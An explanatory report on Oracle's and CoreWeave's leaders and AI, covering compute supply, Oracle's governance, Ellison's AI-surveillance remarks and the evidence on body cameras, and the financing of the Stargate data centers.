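# Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executives and CoreWeave's Michael Intrator on AI

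## Who are these executives, and what do their companies do for AI?

Oracle and CoreWeave rent out the computing power that AI laboratories use to train and run their models. Oracle is based in Austin, Texas. Larry Ellison co-founded it in 1977, and it grew large by selling databases and business software before it moved into data centers. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, bought its first chip in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency.

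Five people have led Oracle and CoreWeave through the AI boom. Larry Ellison is Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer. Safra Catz was its chief executive until September 2025, when Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia took over as joint chief executives. Michael Intrator co-founded CoreWeave and is its chief executive.

### How a laboratory gets its computing power

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them. To train a model, a laboratory feeds it examples, measures how far off its output is, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to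 draw images for video games, suit this work because they do thousands of small calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through its instructions more or less in sequence. The industry calls the total computing power available for this work "compute".

In a statement to the US Senate's commerce committee in May 2025, CoreWeave (2025) said that training compute had grown about 100,000 times between a leading model of 2018 and the frontier models of 2025 (the most capable of their time). That figure looks a little high. The company cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which compounds over seven years to roughly 16,000 to 78,000 times. Even the lower figure is too large an increase for a laboratory to meet with a small set of machines on its own premises.

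The supply chain starts with a chipmaker, usually Nvidia, whose GPUs both Oracle and CoreWeave buy. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power and storage in data centers it owns or leases, buys the chips by the tens of thousands, connects them into clusters that work as one machine, and sells time on them. The building often belongs to a developer, who finds the land, gets the permits and the grid connection, builds the shell and leases it to the provider. A utility or an on-site plant supplies the electricity. The AI laboratory signs a contract with the provider and trains its models over a network connection, usually without owning any of the hardware.

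Keeping such a cluster running is a large part of the provider's service. CoreWeave says a cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber-optic cable and 80,000 connections, and one failed part can slow the whole job or make it fail. Typical clusters perform only 35% to 45% of the calculations their chips could theoretically do. CoreWeave told the senators that it does up to 20% better than public benchmarks. That is the company's own measurement, though it was also then the only cloud provider with a top rating from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

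People in this business measure size by electricity as often as by chips, because power is frequently the harder thing to get. The unit for the largest sites is the gigawatt, one billion watts. CoreWeave's figures for the end of 2024 give a feel for it: more than 250,000 GPUs on about 360 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of everything around it. At that rate one gigawatt would feed about 700,000 GPUs. (Newer chips draw more power each, so the count per gigawatt falls as the hardware improves.)

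In practice the links of the chain overlap. Oracle used to help design chips, but when it published its quarterly results in December 2025, Ellison announced a policy of "chip neutrality", under which Oracle would keep buying Nvidia's GPUs but also be ready to install other makers' chips. Oracle also plans to power some data centers with natural gas fuel cells. It told investors that most of the growth in its order book in the quarter to February 2026 came from large AI contracts in which the customer either pays for the GPUs in advance or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. In the second case, Oracle mainly provides space and power for chips it doesn't own.

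Oracle also uses AI models, building them into the software it sells to banks, hospitals and shops. According to the same December announcement, all of the top five AI models are in Oracle's cloud.

### Who decides at Oracle

Ellison was Oracle's chief executive until September 2014, when the board made him executive chair and appointed Catz and Mark Hurd joint chief executives. Hurd went on leave and died in 2019, and Catz continued as sole chief executive. On 22 September 2025 Oracle (2025) announced that Magouyrk and Sicilia would replace her and that she would become executive vice chair of the board.

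The two successors ran different divisions of Oracle. Magouyrk joined in 2014 from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as a founding member of Oracle's cloud engineering team. He went on to run Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which rents out computing power to customers including AI laboratories. Sicilia joined when Oracle bought his employer, Primavera Systems, and ran the division that makes software for particular industries, such as health care and banking.

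The arrangement has lasted at least a year. In late September 2026, Magouyrk and Sicilia were co-chief executives and Catz was still executive vice chair, according to the Fortune article *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026). A month later, *Oracle CEO* (Holland, 2026) still referred to Sicilia as chief executive.

In *Oracle is embarking on a unique succession experiment*, published in Fortune two days after the announcement, Colvin (2025) asked how much authority Magouyrk and Sicilia have. He wrote that Oracle officially had two chief executives and "arguably four". His argument rests on the role of executive chair, who leads the board and also takes part in running the company. He found this arrangement at 11% of the Fortune 500. "When you're executive chair, the buck stops with you," the corporate governance expert Charles Elson told him. Colvin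 thought that Ellison had dropped that title years ago and become simply chairman. But he argued that a board can hardly have an executive vice chair unless its chair is also an executive, whatever the title. Magouyrk and Sicilia would then have two executives above them, and neither would have the last word even at their own level because they share the job.

Oracle's proxy statement of 26 September 2025, which sets out what shareholders will vote on, resolved part of this puzzle within the week. It lists Ellison as Executive Chair continuously since September 2014, so he holds the post in name too (Oracle, 2025). Another Oracle veteran, Jeffrey Henley, already had Catz's new title, which Colvin had described as "previously unheard-of". Neither correction undermines Colvin's main point, and the first strengthens it.

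Ellison held 1.16 billion Oracle shares on 19 September 2025, or 40.6% of the total. The next largest holder listed, the fund manager Vanguard, had 5.3%. Every Oracle share carries one vote, and the company presents this as a check on Ellison because it keeps his votes in proportion to his economic stake. But 40.6% is a majority of the votes cast at any meeting where fewer than about 81% of the shares vote. His percentage has probably fallen since then, because Oracle sold $20 billion of new stock in the summer of 2026 at $141 a share. If Ellison neither bought nor sold, that would leave him with around 38%.

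However, eight of the 13 directors Oracle nominated in 2025 were independent of management, and only independent directors sit on the board's standing committees. The board says it separates the two roles to let the chief executives concentrate on strategy, operations and "corporate vision". Magouyrk, at least, has gained some of a chief executive's usual authority. When Oracle hired a new chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, in April 2026, it specified that she would report to him (Oracle, 2026).

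That detail also suggests that the two chief executives are not quite equals, and the pay figures agree. The stock options that came with their promotions had a value of $621.7 million for Magouyrk and $248.7 million for Sicilia on the day of the grant, as Gerut reports. Oracle justifies the size of these awards by the competition for experienced cloud and AI leaders. The balance of the business has moved towards Magouyrk as well. In Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to May 2026, cloud services of all kinds make up 51% of revenue, against 37% two years before. Within that cloud revenue, the share of applications fell from 65% to 47% over the same two years. Infrastructure, Magouyrk's old division, has therefore overtaken the applications side, and by itself it now brings in a little over a quarter of Oracle's revenue. (Not all of that is AI. Plenty of ordinary companies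 rent Oracle's servers too.)

Ellison still appears to be active at Oracle. In the announcement of the succession, he looked forward to years of working "side-by-side" with the new chief executives, and said that he and Catz would go on "helping to guide Oracle's direction, growth and success". In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, his base salary rose from $1 to $950,000 and he received a $4.9 million cash bonus, both the same as theirs. The chief executives run very large businesses from day to day, so I wouldn't call them figureheads. But I doubt either of them would prevail against Ellison on a question he cares about, such as whom Oracle builds for and how much it bets on AI.

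All three have a strong interest in the share price. Magouyrk and Sicilia can profit from their options only if the stock rises above $308, and Ellison can profit from his new ones only if it rises above $280. The stock was at $137 in late September 2026.

### From mining cryptocurrency to renting out GPUs

Intrator founded CoreWeave with Brannin McBee and Brian Venturo. He had previously run Hudson Ridge Asset Management, a natural gas hedge fund. The company says they started in a garage. They bought one GPU in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency, which means having a computer do repetitive calculations in return for newly issued digital coins. They then bought hundreds more, and later thousands.

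Mining left the founders with a stock of chips that could do other things, so they looked for better-paying uses. They found visual effects, where studios need GPUs to compute the images in a film, and then AI. In 2020 they launched CoreWeave as what they called the world's first specialized cloud. The next year it had more of Nvidia's A40 chips than anyone else in North America. CoreWeave says the big change in scale began around 2022, when people realized how much more compute it would take to train larger models. By 2023 it had three data centers with more than 17,000 GPUs, a small number compared with what it has built since.

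The trade press calls a company like CoreWeave a "neocloud", meaning a specialized AI cloud, unlike the hyperscalers, the giant general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Intrator explained the difference on 28 March 2025, the day CoreWeave went public, in an interview with Brady (2025), *The CEO of CoreWeave explains why they went public*. He said the hyperscalers had built a minivan that was "really good at everything, but not great at anything". That design suited websites and databases, which run on ordinary processors, but not thousands of GPUs working in parallel on one problem. CoreWeave wrote its software only for that kind of GPU work.

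He named two other skills the business needs that have little to do with computer science. One is understanding power markets, where a gas trader's background helps. The other is raising money on a very large scale, and he said openly that the company went public to help it do this, since a public company can borrow more cheaply.

Investors paid $40 a share when CoreWeave went public, and the stock closed its first day just below that, which valued the company at about $19 billion. At the listing, the founders held a class of stock with ten votes a share, while the public bought ordinary shares with one vote each. This gave the founders more control than their share of the company alone would have given them. Oracle has no equivalent class of stock.

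CoreWeave's weak point at the time was its dependence on two customers, which Brady notes supplied 77% of its revenue. Intrator did not dispute this. He said Microsoft had been about 60% of revenue, and a new contract with OpenAI for just under $12 billion had brought Microsoft's share below half. He thought any company serving this market would end up in the same position, because very few organizations want a three-gigawatt facility. This is a fair description of the market, though one would also expect it from a chief executive who had just sold shares in such a company.

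### What a provider can see, and what it can stop

The executives of Oracle and CoreWeave matter to AI governance because anyone who wants to train a model on tens of thousands of GPUs, but does not own them, needs a firm like theirs to agree to rent them out. Neither company makes a leading frontier model.

The provider therefore knows who is renting the largest clusters, how big they are and when they start running, in many cases long before the public hears of a new model. It may know more, since the software CoreWeave runs on its clusters monitors customers' training and inference environments to catch faults and keep the machines busy. That data would not necessarily show what a model is for or what it can do. Still, providers would be among the best sources for a government trying to find out who is training an unusually large model.

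A provider could also, in principle, turn a customer away or cut one off, and a shortage of compute increases that power. In March 2025, Intrator said many clients were waiting for capacity, and a year later Oracle still said demand for cloud infrastructure exceeded supply. A laboratory that lost a big cluster during such a shortage could not quickly rent another.

But a company that gets 77% of its revenue from two clients can't easily drop one of them, whatever it thinks of that client's safety practices, and the contracts are worth billions of dollars. Where the customer owns the chips, as at some of Oracle's sites, the provider could switch off the power but would have no right to rent the machines to somebody else. The threat is therefore more believable against a small or unknown customer than against the frontier laboratories, which rent the most.

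## What did Ellison say about AI surveillance, and what does he want AI used for?

Besides renting out computing power, Oracle sells cameras and software to the police. Ellison made his most quoted statement about AI while describing those products to financial analysts on 12 September 2024.

### The remark of September 2024

Ellison spoke last that day. Oracle's (2024) program lists an hour and a quarter of questions and answers for him and 19 minutes for Catz, then chief executive. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes the relevant part of his answer at length but omits the question.

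He began with schools, where AI cameras would recognize anyone who didn't belong on campus and alert someone immediately. Then he turned to the police. Oracle had redesigned the body camera, he said, as two lenses on a vest, connected to the officer's smartphone, and it cost $70. (He guessed that a normal one costs $7,000, which is far too high for the device alone.)

This camera never stops recording. An officer can ask for privacy for two minutes in the bathroom or an hour at lunch. Oracle will hide that part of the video but keep it, so that a judge can order its release later. The camera sends its video to headquarters, where AI watches it continuously. Ellison's example was a case in Memphis, where police officers fatally beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023. Under Ellison's system, software would recognize such a beating as it happened, set off an alarm and notify the chief of police.

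Ellison argued that this would make the police behave well, then said the same of everyone else: "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting everything". Squad cars would carry cameras too. Autonomous drones would follow fleeing cars, so officers wouldn't have to chase them at high speed, and would fly to forest fires to look for whoever started them. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, also lists cameras on dashboards and front doors.

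For most of the passage "we" means Oracle, since officers ask "Oracle" for privacy and "we" then promise not to listen in. When Ellison says "we're going to have supervision", he seems to include the police departments that would get the alerts. In the sentence about citizens, "we" could mean Oracle alone or Oracle and the police, but the recordings go through Oracle's system in both readings. The court order he mentioned protects officers on their breaks. He sets no such limit on footage of the public in the published passage, and he doesn't say how long anyone would keep it.

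### Was he warning, predicting or selling?

By 2026 the sentence was being quoted without the rest of the talk. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* presented it as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy" and described Ellison as "clearly concerned", which is a misreading. Interface (2024), a trade magazine very hostile to the idea, reported that he finished by saying there were many opportunities to exploit AI and "the world is going to be a better place" for it. He had also just told the audience what the camera costs.

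Reports at the time presented Ellison as favoring AI surveillance. In *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, Hetzner (2024) wrote that Ellison saw a growing opportunity for Oracle to help authorities analyze video from millions of cameras. Oracle did not respond when Hetzner asked for clarification. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also described the remark as advocacy. Its partly AI-generated entry, *Oracle's Larry Ellison Advocates AI-Powered Mass Surveillance* (2024), classed the plan as a possible future hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

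Ellison phrased it as a prediction, but "selling" is the best single word for what he was doing, because he was talking to people who estimate the value of Oracle's shares about a business Oracle was already in. Oracle launched its package for police and other emergency services in November 2022 (Oracle, 2022), and by October 2023 several departments in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas had chosen it, according to Oracle. Interface thought this part of the session was clearly unscripted, which is a reason not to put too much weight on his exact wording. But the underlying idea was not new for him. After the attacks of September 2001, he offered the US government free Oracle software for a national identity database.

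The product is more modest than the one he described. Oracle (2025) announced in October that the sheriff's office of Wright County, Minnesota, was using its body cameras. About 70% of the county's 176 sworn staff had one, and live streaming to the command center was planned but not yet in use. The camera does record constantly. An Oracle manager told Police1, a news site for law enforcement, that it films in the background and that an agency can recover up to five days of video even if the officer never pressed record.

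The AI alarm is harder to find. The service terms that Oracle (2025) issued that month list recording and live viewing by a colleague elsewhere, but no software that detects misconduct. The new features that Oracle (2025) announced for the package on the same day as the Wright County deal use AI to draw charts, take dictation and look up license plates. The terms also list connections to other companies' street cameras, drone cameras and gunshot detectors. Oracle marks several connections in the document as still in development, which may include some of these. A police department that bought all of them would have a good part of the network Ellison talked about, but without the AI alarm.

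### The case for constant recording, and the case against

Ellison's argument is much stronger for watching the police than for watching the public. Officers may use force on other people, and a camera that they control is a weak check on them. Interface cites a 2023 BBC investigation that found more than 150 reports of camera misuse in England and Wales, including officers who deleted footage and others who switched their cameras off when they used force. They couldn't do the latter if the cameras had no off switch. A live alarm might also stop an assault instead of just preserving evidence of it. The beating in Memphis continued even though the officers wore body cameras and a police camera on a pole also filmed it. That counts against the idea that recording alone deters violence, but it is also Ellison's reason for wanting AI to watch the video live.

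He could add that a complete record protects people whom the police falsely accuse, and that high-speed chases kill bystanders.

In Police1's *AI in policing*, Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Alliance, Nebraska, agreed with much of Ellison's talk but warned of a "chilling effect", in which fear leads people to change their lawful behavior. A person who knows that software logs every face at a protest may stay home, and nobody will record that as a harm. Lukens also pointed out that many departments let people ask an officer to turn the camera off. If it secretly keeps recording, a frightened witness who asked for it to be turned off has been misled.

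Ellison's critics doubt that governments would use AI surveillance only against crime. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), which quotes the remark, the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of AI to track immigrants, journalists, legal observers and protesters. The essay argues that the real aim of such systems is often social control.

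US law limits this more tightly than Lukens suggested. He cited a 2020 ruling by a three-judge panel that allowed Baltimore's police to film the city from aircraft. The full appeals court reversed that ruling in June 2021, holding that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment by using the aerial program to track people's movements over time without a warrant. Ellison's drones and street cameras could raise the same issue if police used them that way.

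AI surveillance also makes mistakes. 404 Media lists school weapon detectors that flagged notebooks and missed real weapons, facial recognition that misidentified Black men, and police who responded to sounds mistaken for gunshots. Even a fairly good detector produces a lot of false alarms when it runs constantly. Suppose it raised one false alarm per 100 hours of video. Wright County's 176 staff would generate about 7,000 hours in a 40-hour week, and so around 70 false alarms, probably many more than the number of real assaults. Supervisors who get ten a day will soon start ignoring them.

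Better software would reduce the errors, but it would also make mass monitoring more practical. Until recently, most camera footage went unwatched because watching it took too many people. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates that having an AI model analyze video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, monitoring one camera day and night costs under $900 a year. Staffing a single guard post around the clock costs far more because it takes at least four people.

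The most serious objection is that Oracle would hold the archive. 404 Media points out that under Ellison's plan, the company would store and analyze the footage, rather than a public police department. A promise that nobody will look without a court order depends on Oracle keeping it, and on a law that requires it to. Oracle's record doesn't establish that it would. A 2022 class action accused it of building dossiers on some five billion people for advertising, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $115 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing. Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025) notes that Oracle took its name from a CIA project and that the CIA was its first customer. That proves nothing about misuse, but it shows that selling data systems to security agencies was Oracle's original business. Published limits on retention and access, with an outside auditor,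 would answer much of this objection, but Ellison didn't offer any.

### Does recording make people behave better?

Ellison's claim about behavior is partly testable, because researchers have run randomized trials of police body cameras. In the best-known trial, held in Rialto, California, in 2012–13, researchers randomly assigned 988 shifts, worked by 54 officers over a year, to have cameras or not. Officers used force 8 times on the shifts with cameras and 17 times on the others. These numbers are small, and since the same officers worked both kinds of shift, habits from one could carry over to the other. The Rialto figures that people usually quote are larger. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, a review of 52 studies, lists a fall of 61.4% in the use of force and 91.3% in complaints. But these figures compare the trial year with earlier years, so they include the effects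 of anything else that changed in Rialto in the meantime.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, did not reproduce the result. David Yokum and colleagues (PNAS, 2019) randomly assigned about 2,200 officers to wear a camera or go without. They found no statistically significant effect on use of force, complaints or the other outcomes they measured.

*Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, the 2020 review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that pools studies in social policy, covered 30 studies. It reports no clear overall effect on the use of force, with results that varied widely from place to place. Across the 22 studies that counted complaints, officers with cameras received 16.6% fewer, a result that only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.042). Officers or citizens may behave better when there is a camera, or people may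 be less inclined to complain when they know there is a video.

Another finding favors Ellison. Barak Ariel, who led the Rialto study, and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed data from several trials and compared police forces by how closely their officers followed the rule to keep cameras on. Use of force was 37% lower than without cameras where officers followed the rule, and 71% higher where they chose when to record. The trials didn't randomize compliance, so this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if the problem were officers' ability to turn cameras off.

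| Evidence | Design | Use of force | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto, 2012–13 | 988 shifts, 54 officers, randomized by shift | 8 incidents with cameras, 17 without | Down 91.3% on earlier years |
| Washington, DC, 2019 | About 2,200 officers, randomized by officer | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Campbell review, 2020 | 30 studies pooled | No clear effect, large variation | Down 16.6% |

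*What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras* also reports the most encouraging result on citizens, from a randomized trial at English railway stations. The odds of an assault on staff were 47% lower when they wore cameras. Passengers in that trial faced a visible camera worn by a person they were dealing with. None of these trials tested AI that watches the public at large.

The way cameras are thought to change behavior gives some idea of how far the results would apply to AI surveillance. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* describes cameras as signaling a higher chance of being caught and making people more aware of themselves. In the trials, usually nobody watched the video unless there was a complaint or a court case. Continuous AI monitoring would raise the chance that somebody notices, so it could well deter more than the cameras in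 Washington did. But it would also discourage lawful conduct, such as going to a meeting, and the trials, which counted force, complaints and assaults, had no way of measuring that.

### One database for a whole country

Ellison next proposed giving AI far more than video. He wanted each government to bring together all its data about its citizens, including health records and genetic data, so that an AI model could use it. Speaking by video link with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2025, he said governments collect huge amounts of this data but keep it in pieces. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants a country's data has to go to "these 3,000 databases". He promised that combining the data would improve public services, save money and reduce fraud.

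A hospital can't easily learn which treatments work if test results, prescriptions and death records sit in separate systems that can't exchange data. But the separation also protects people. A thief who breaks into one of 3,000 databases gets only one kind of record, and an official who wants to combine someone's tax file with their medical history has to ask for it. A single store removes both protections, and whoever runs it becomes very hard to replace. Oracle would be a natural bidder to run it, because it sells databases and, since buying the records company Cerner in 2022, hospital systems.

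Blair was not a neutral interviewer. In September 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported that Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021. The institute advises governments around the world, often on technology, and in the month of the Dubai talk it published a plan for a national data library in Britain. It has told critics that it is independent of Oracle and doesn't promote the company's products. Blair already supported the general idea, since he tried to introduce national identity cards in Britain as prime minister, long before this money arrived. The donations more plausibly helped spread a view he and Ellison already shared than changed his mind. They paid for a much larger organization to promote it, with staff close to ministers in many countries.

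### Oracle's role at TikTok

Oracle already looks after a very large store of personal data from TikTok. When the US government pressed the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of it in America, Oracle became the company that would guard it. Under the plan Ma described in September 2025, Oracle would keep users' data secure and re-create the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. Ma connected this to the "best behavior" remark and asked Oracle for comment, but the company did not immediately respond.

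The deal closed in January 2026, and a new joint venture took over data protection for US users, the US algorithm and content moderation. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX own 15% each, while ByteDance keeps just under 20%. As the venture's "trusted security partner", Oracle stores US users' data in its cloud and hosts the algorithm there while the venture retrains it on American data. Oracle also audits whether the venture complies with the security terms it agreed with the government.

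This gives Oracle custody of the data and a good view of how the system works. The venture decides what to remove from TikTok, not Oracle, and guarding data is different from watching the people it describes. The weak point is that Oracle owns 15% of the company it audits, so users and the government rely on an auditor with a stake in the business.

### Cancer, crops and a tax on robots

Surveillance is a small part of what Ellison says in public about AI. He talks far more about medicine and food. His keynote at Oracle's 2025 conference, reproduced in *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), covered faster cancer detection, pathogen identification, robotic greenhouses and biometric log-ins to replace passwords.

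In slides for analysts that autumn, Oracle (2025) proposed editing the genes of wheat so that it yields 20% more food per acre and turns carbon dioxide into calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. AI would help search plant DNA for the right genes and would measure the results from satellite images. The stated goal is to lower carbon dioxide in the atmosphere from 440 to 400 parts per million. That would mean removing roughly 300 billion tonnes of the gas, or about eight years of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. Another slide describes corn that takes its nitrogen from the air, so that farmers who can't afford fertilizer don't need it.

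In October 2026, at the same annual conference in Las Vegas, Ellison went further, telling Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, that most types of cancer would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. He said the cures would reach the whole world, not only the rich. He expected surgical robots to see tumors at the level of single cells and remove them with very little damage to healthy tissue. He also wanted Oracle's health software to connect to hospitals that use rival systems, so that patients anywhere could join clinical trials. The fullest account of his remarks is *Oracle's Vision*, a Hebrew article by Ayala Or-El (2026) for the Israeli news site ynet.

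Five years is very hard to believe. A cancer drug usually needs several years of trials because doctors have to wait to see whether patients survive, and finding drugs faster doesn't shorten that wait much. "Cancer" is also hundreds of diseases with different causes. Ten years is harder to rule out, given how quickly AI is improving, but it would still require success against most of those diseases almost at once, followed by a rollout to countries that lack much older treatments. His proposal on clinical trials is the most practical part, since recruiting patients is slow and big research hospitals draw on a narrow range of people.

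Ellison then said that robots would do more and more work, and that governments should tax the economic value robots produce instead of people's labor. The revenue would pay everyone a "universal high income". If labor makes up 80% of the cost of a house, for example, and robots do all the building, he said the cost could fall by 80%.

That figure leaves out the cost of the robots and of the land, which is the expensive part in many cities. The deeper problem is that if competition pushes the price of a robot-built house close to the cost of materials, buyers gain a lot but little profit is left to tax. If the government taxes the output instead, the house becomes more expensive again. A country could probably have some of both, cheaper goods and a decent payment to everyone, but how much of each depends on the tax rate and on who owns the robots. Or-El's account includes no tax rate and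 no method for separating a robot's contribution from that of the people and machines around it.

Ellison described a future in which AI makes everyone richer, healthier and, he hoped, wiser. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, one of Oracle's largest customers, was a guest at the same event and warned of many dangers on the way there.

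## What have they promised to build, and can it be paid for?

Oracle's largest AI commitment is its work for OpenAI under Stargate, a program of US data centers that President Donald Trump announced at the White House on 21 January 2025. A photograph in Nolan (2025), *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, shows Ellison at the announcement with Altman and Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investor SoftBank.

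OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would put in the first equity. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle would build and run the computing system with Nvidia and OpenAI. Ellison said at the White House that ten buildings were already under construction in Texas. Elon Musk replied within hours that the partners didn't have the money.

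By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) was using "Stargate" as the name for its whole infrastructure program, in which different partners develop different sites. It announced five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion within three years. SoftBank would develop two, in Ohio and Texas, and Oracle would develop the other three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and Wisconsin. According to a New York Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025), Oracle would also finance its three sites. Developing and financing them would be a much larger commitment than the January announcement had given Oracle.

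### What is running, and what is late

The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is the success so far. In September 2026 Magouyrk told analysts that Oracle had handed over six of its eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 75% of the planned capacity. *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Constellation Research's account of the call, also reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. Oracle installed 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in one quarter. Even so, 618 megawatts is only about 6% of the 10 gigawatts that Stargate's partners promised. The next campus is in Shackelford County, where Oracle expected to deliver the first systems to customers by the end of November.

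The New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, is in the most trouble. Oracle plans to rent a campus there with 2.45 gigawatts of power from on-site natural gas fuel cells. The gas has to arrive by a pipeline that was delayed to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). SemiAnalysis thought the gas problems could delay the project by a year or two, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

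On 10 September 2026, Magouyrk said that construction in New Mexico was going well. He added that neither that project nor the one in Wisconsin, where Oracle was still working with regulators on a grid connection, would affect the company's forecasts for the fiscal year, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Two weeks later, Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported that Oracle had invoked the contract clause for events outside a party's control because of energy delays. The two statements are compatible, because construction can go well while power is delayed. But a finished building earns nothing without electricity, so analysts who heard only the first statement would have been too optimistic.

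The power plant also needs an air quality permit. Opponents include state lawmakers and community groups. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put the projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, twice Albuquerque's. By October the figure was 8.8 million tons. Oracle had announced a renewable energy plan by then, but the renewable power might not supply the site directly (Willis, 2026, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*). Construction of the plant had not started by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). At the end of October, neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would rule officially on the permit timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico considered unrealistic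 (*Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*, 2026).

Oracle says fuel cells make electricity "with minimal emissions". That is fair for soot and smog, because the cells don't burn the gas, but not for carbon dioxide. Running at 2.45 gigawatts all year, the campus would use about 21.5 million megawatt-hours. Dividing 8.8 million tons by that gives 0.41 tons per megawatt-hour, about the same as a modern gas-fired power station. (The 8.8 million tons is a ceiling, so actual emissions could be lower.)

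In Michigan, the developer Related Digital planned a campus of more than a gigawatt for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township. The township board refused to rezone the land in September 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled. State regulators approved the electricity contracts that December, although the attorney general objected that there had been no full hearing. In the same week the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund the $10 billion project. Oracle said the developer had chosen another partner.

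### How the money moves

Oracle usually leases the buildings and buys the GPUs up front, often with borrowed money. Customers then repay Oracle over several years under contract.

Oracle reports the contracts as "remaining performance obligations", which means contracted revenue it has not yet earned. These stood at $664 billion at the end of August 2026, more than eight years of revenue at the current rate. Oracle expects to earn about half of this within three years.

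Oracle's (2026) results for the quarter to August include these figures:

- Capital spending was $28.5 billion, more than half of what Oracle had spent in the whole previous year ($55.7 billion).
- Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, was minus $5.4 billion. It had been minus $23.7 billion in the previous fiscal year.
- Borrowings were $125.3 billion, down from $129.5 billion in May because Oracle sold shares instead of bonds over the summer.

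The cash flow looks better than it would have a year earlier because customers paid Oracle $11.4 billion so far in advance that accounting rules treat the payments partly as loans. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion. The prepayments are real cash and reduce Oracle's risk, but Oracle now owes those customers computing power.

Oracle expects its spending to rise further, to between $90 billion and $95 billion in the year to May 2027, against revenue of at least $90 billion, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Oracle Q1 Results*. Prepayments and other arrangements should keep its net outlay to $70 billion or less. Magouyrk told analysts to "uncouple" Oracle's capital spending from its growth, because customers can bring their own hardware. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, said each project generates strong free cash flow soon after it starts up.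 But she was using post-tax EBITDA, a profit measure that excludes interest and the cost of chips wearing out, two of the biggest expenses in this business.

Lenders have started to charge Oracle more. The company sold 40-year bonds at 6.10% in September 2025 and at 6.85% in February 2026, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, a close reading of its annual report in the capefearadvisors newsletter. Part of the rise may reflect interest rates in general. The newsletter also points to the report's warning that data-center leases "typically do not align" with customer contracts in length or price. In late 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, so it will owe rent on many of these buildings long after a five-year contract has ended.

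### Can OpenAI pay $60 billion a year?

OpenAI puts its agreement with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts, at more than $300 billion over five years. (Capefearadvisors wrote that neither company had ever stated this figure, but it is in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement. The newsletter is right that nobody has disclosed how much of Oracle's backlog is OpenAI's.)

OpenAI's $300 billion bill from Oracle over five years averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The average yearly bill would therefore be about 120% of OpenAI's current revenue, before OpenAI paid its staff or any other cloud provider.

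This calculation assumes equal payments, full delivery and no growth in OpenAI's sales, none of which is realistic. OpenAI pays for capacity as it arrives, so its bills start lower and rise over time. The contract works out at about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, so the 618 megawatts at Abilene would cost around $8 billion a year, which OpenAI can afford.

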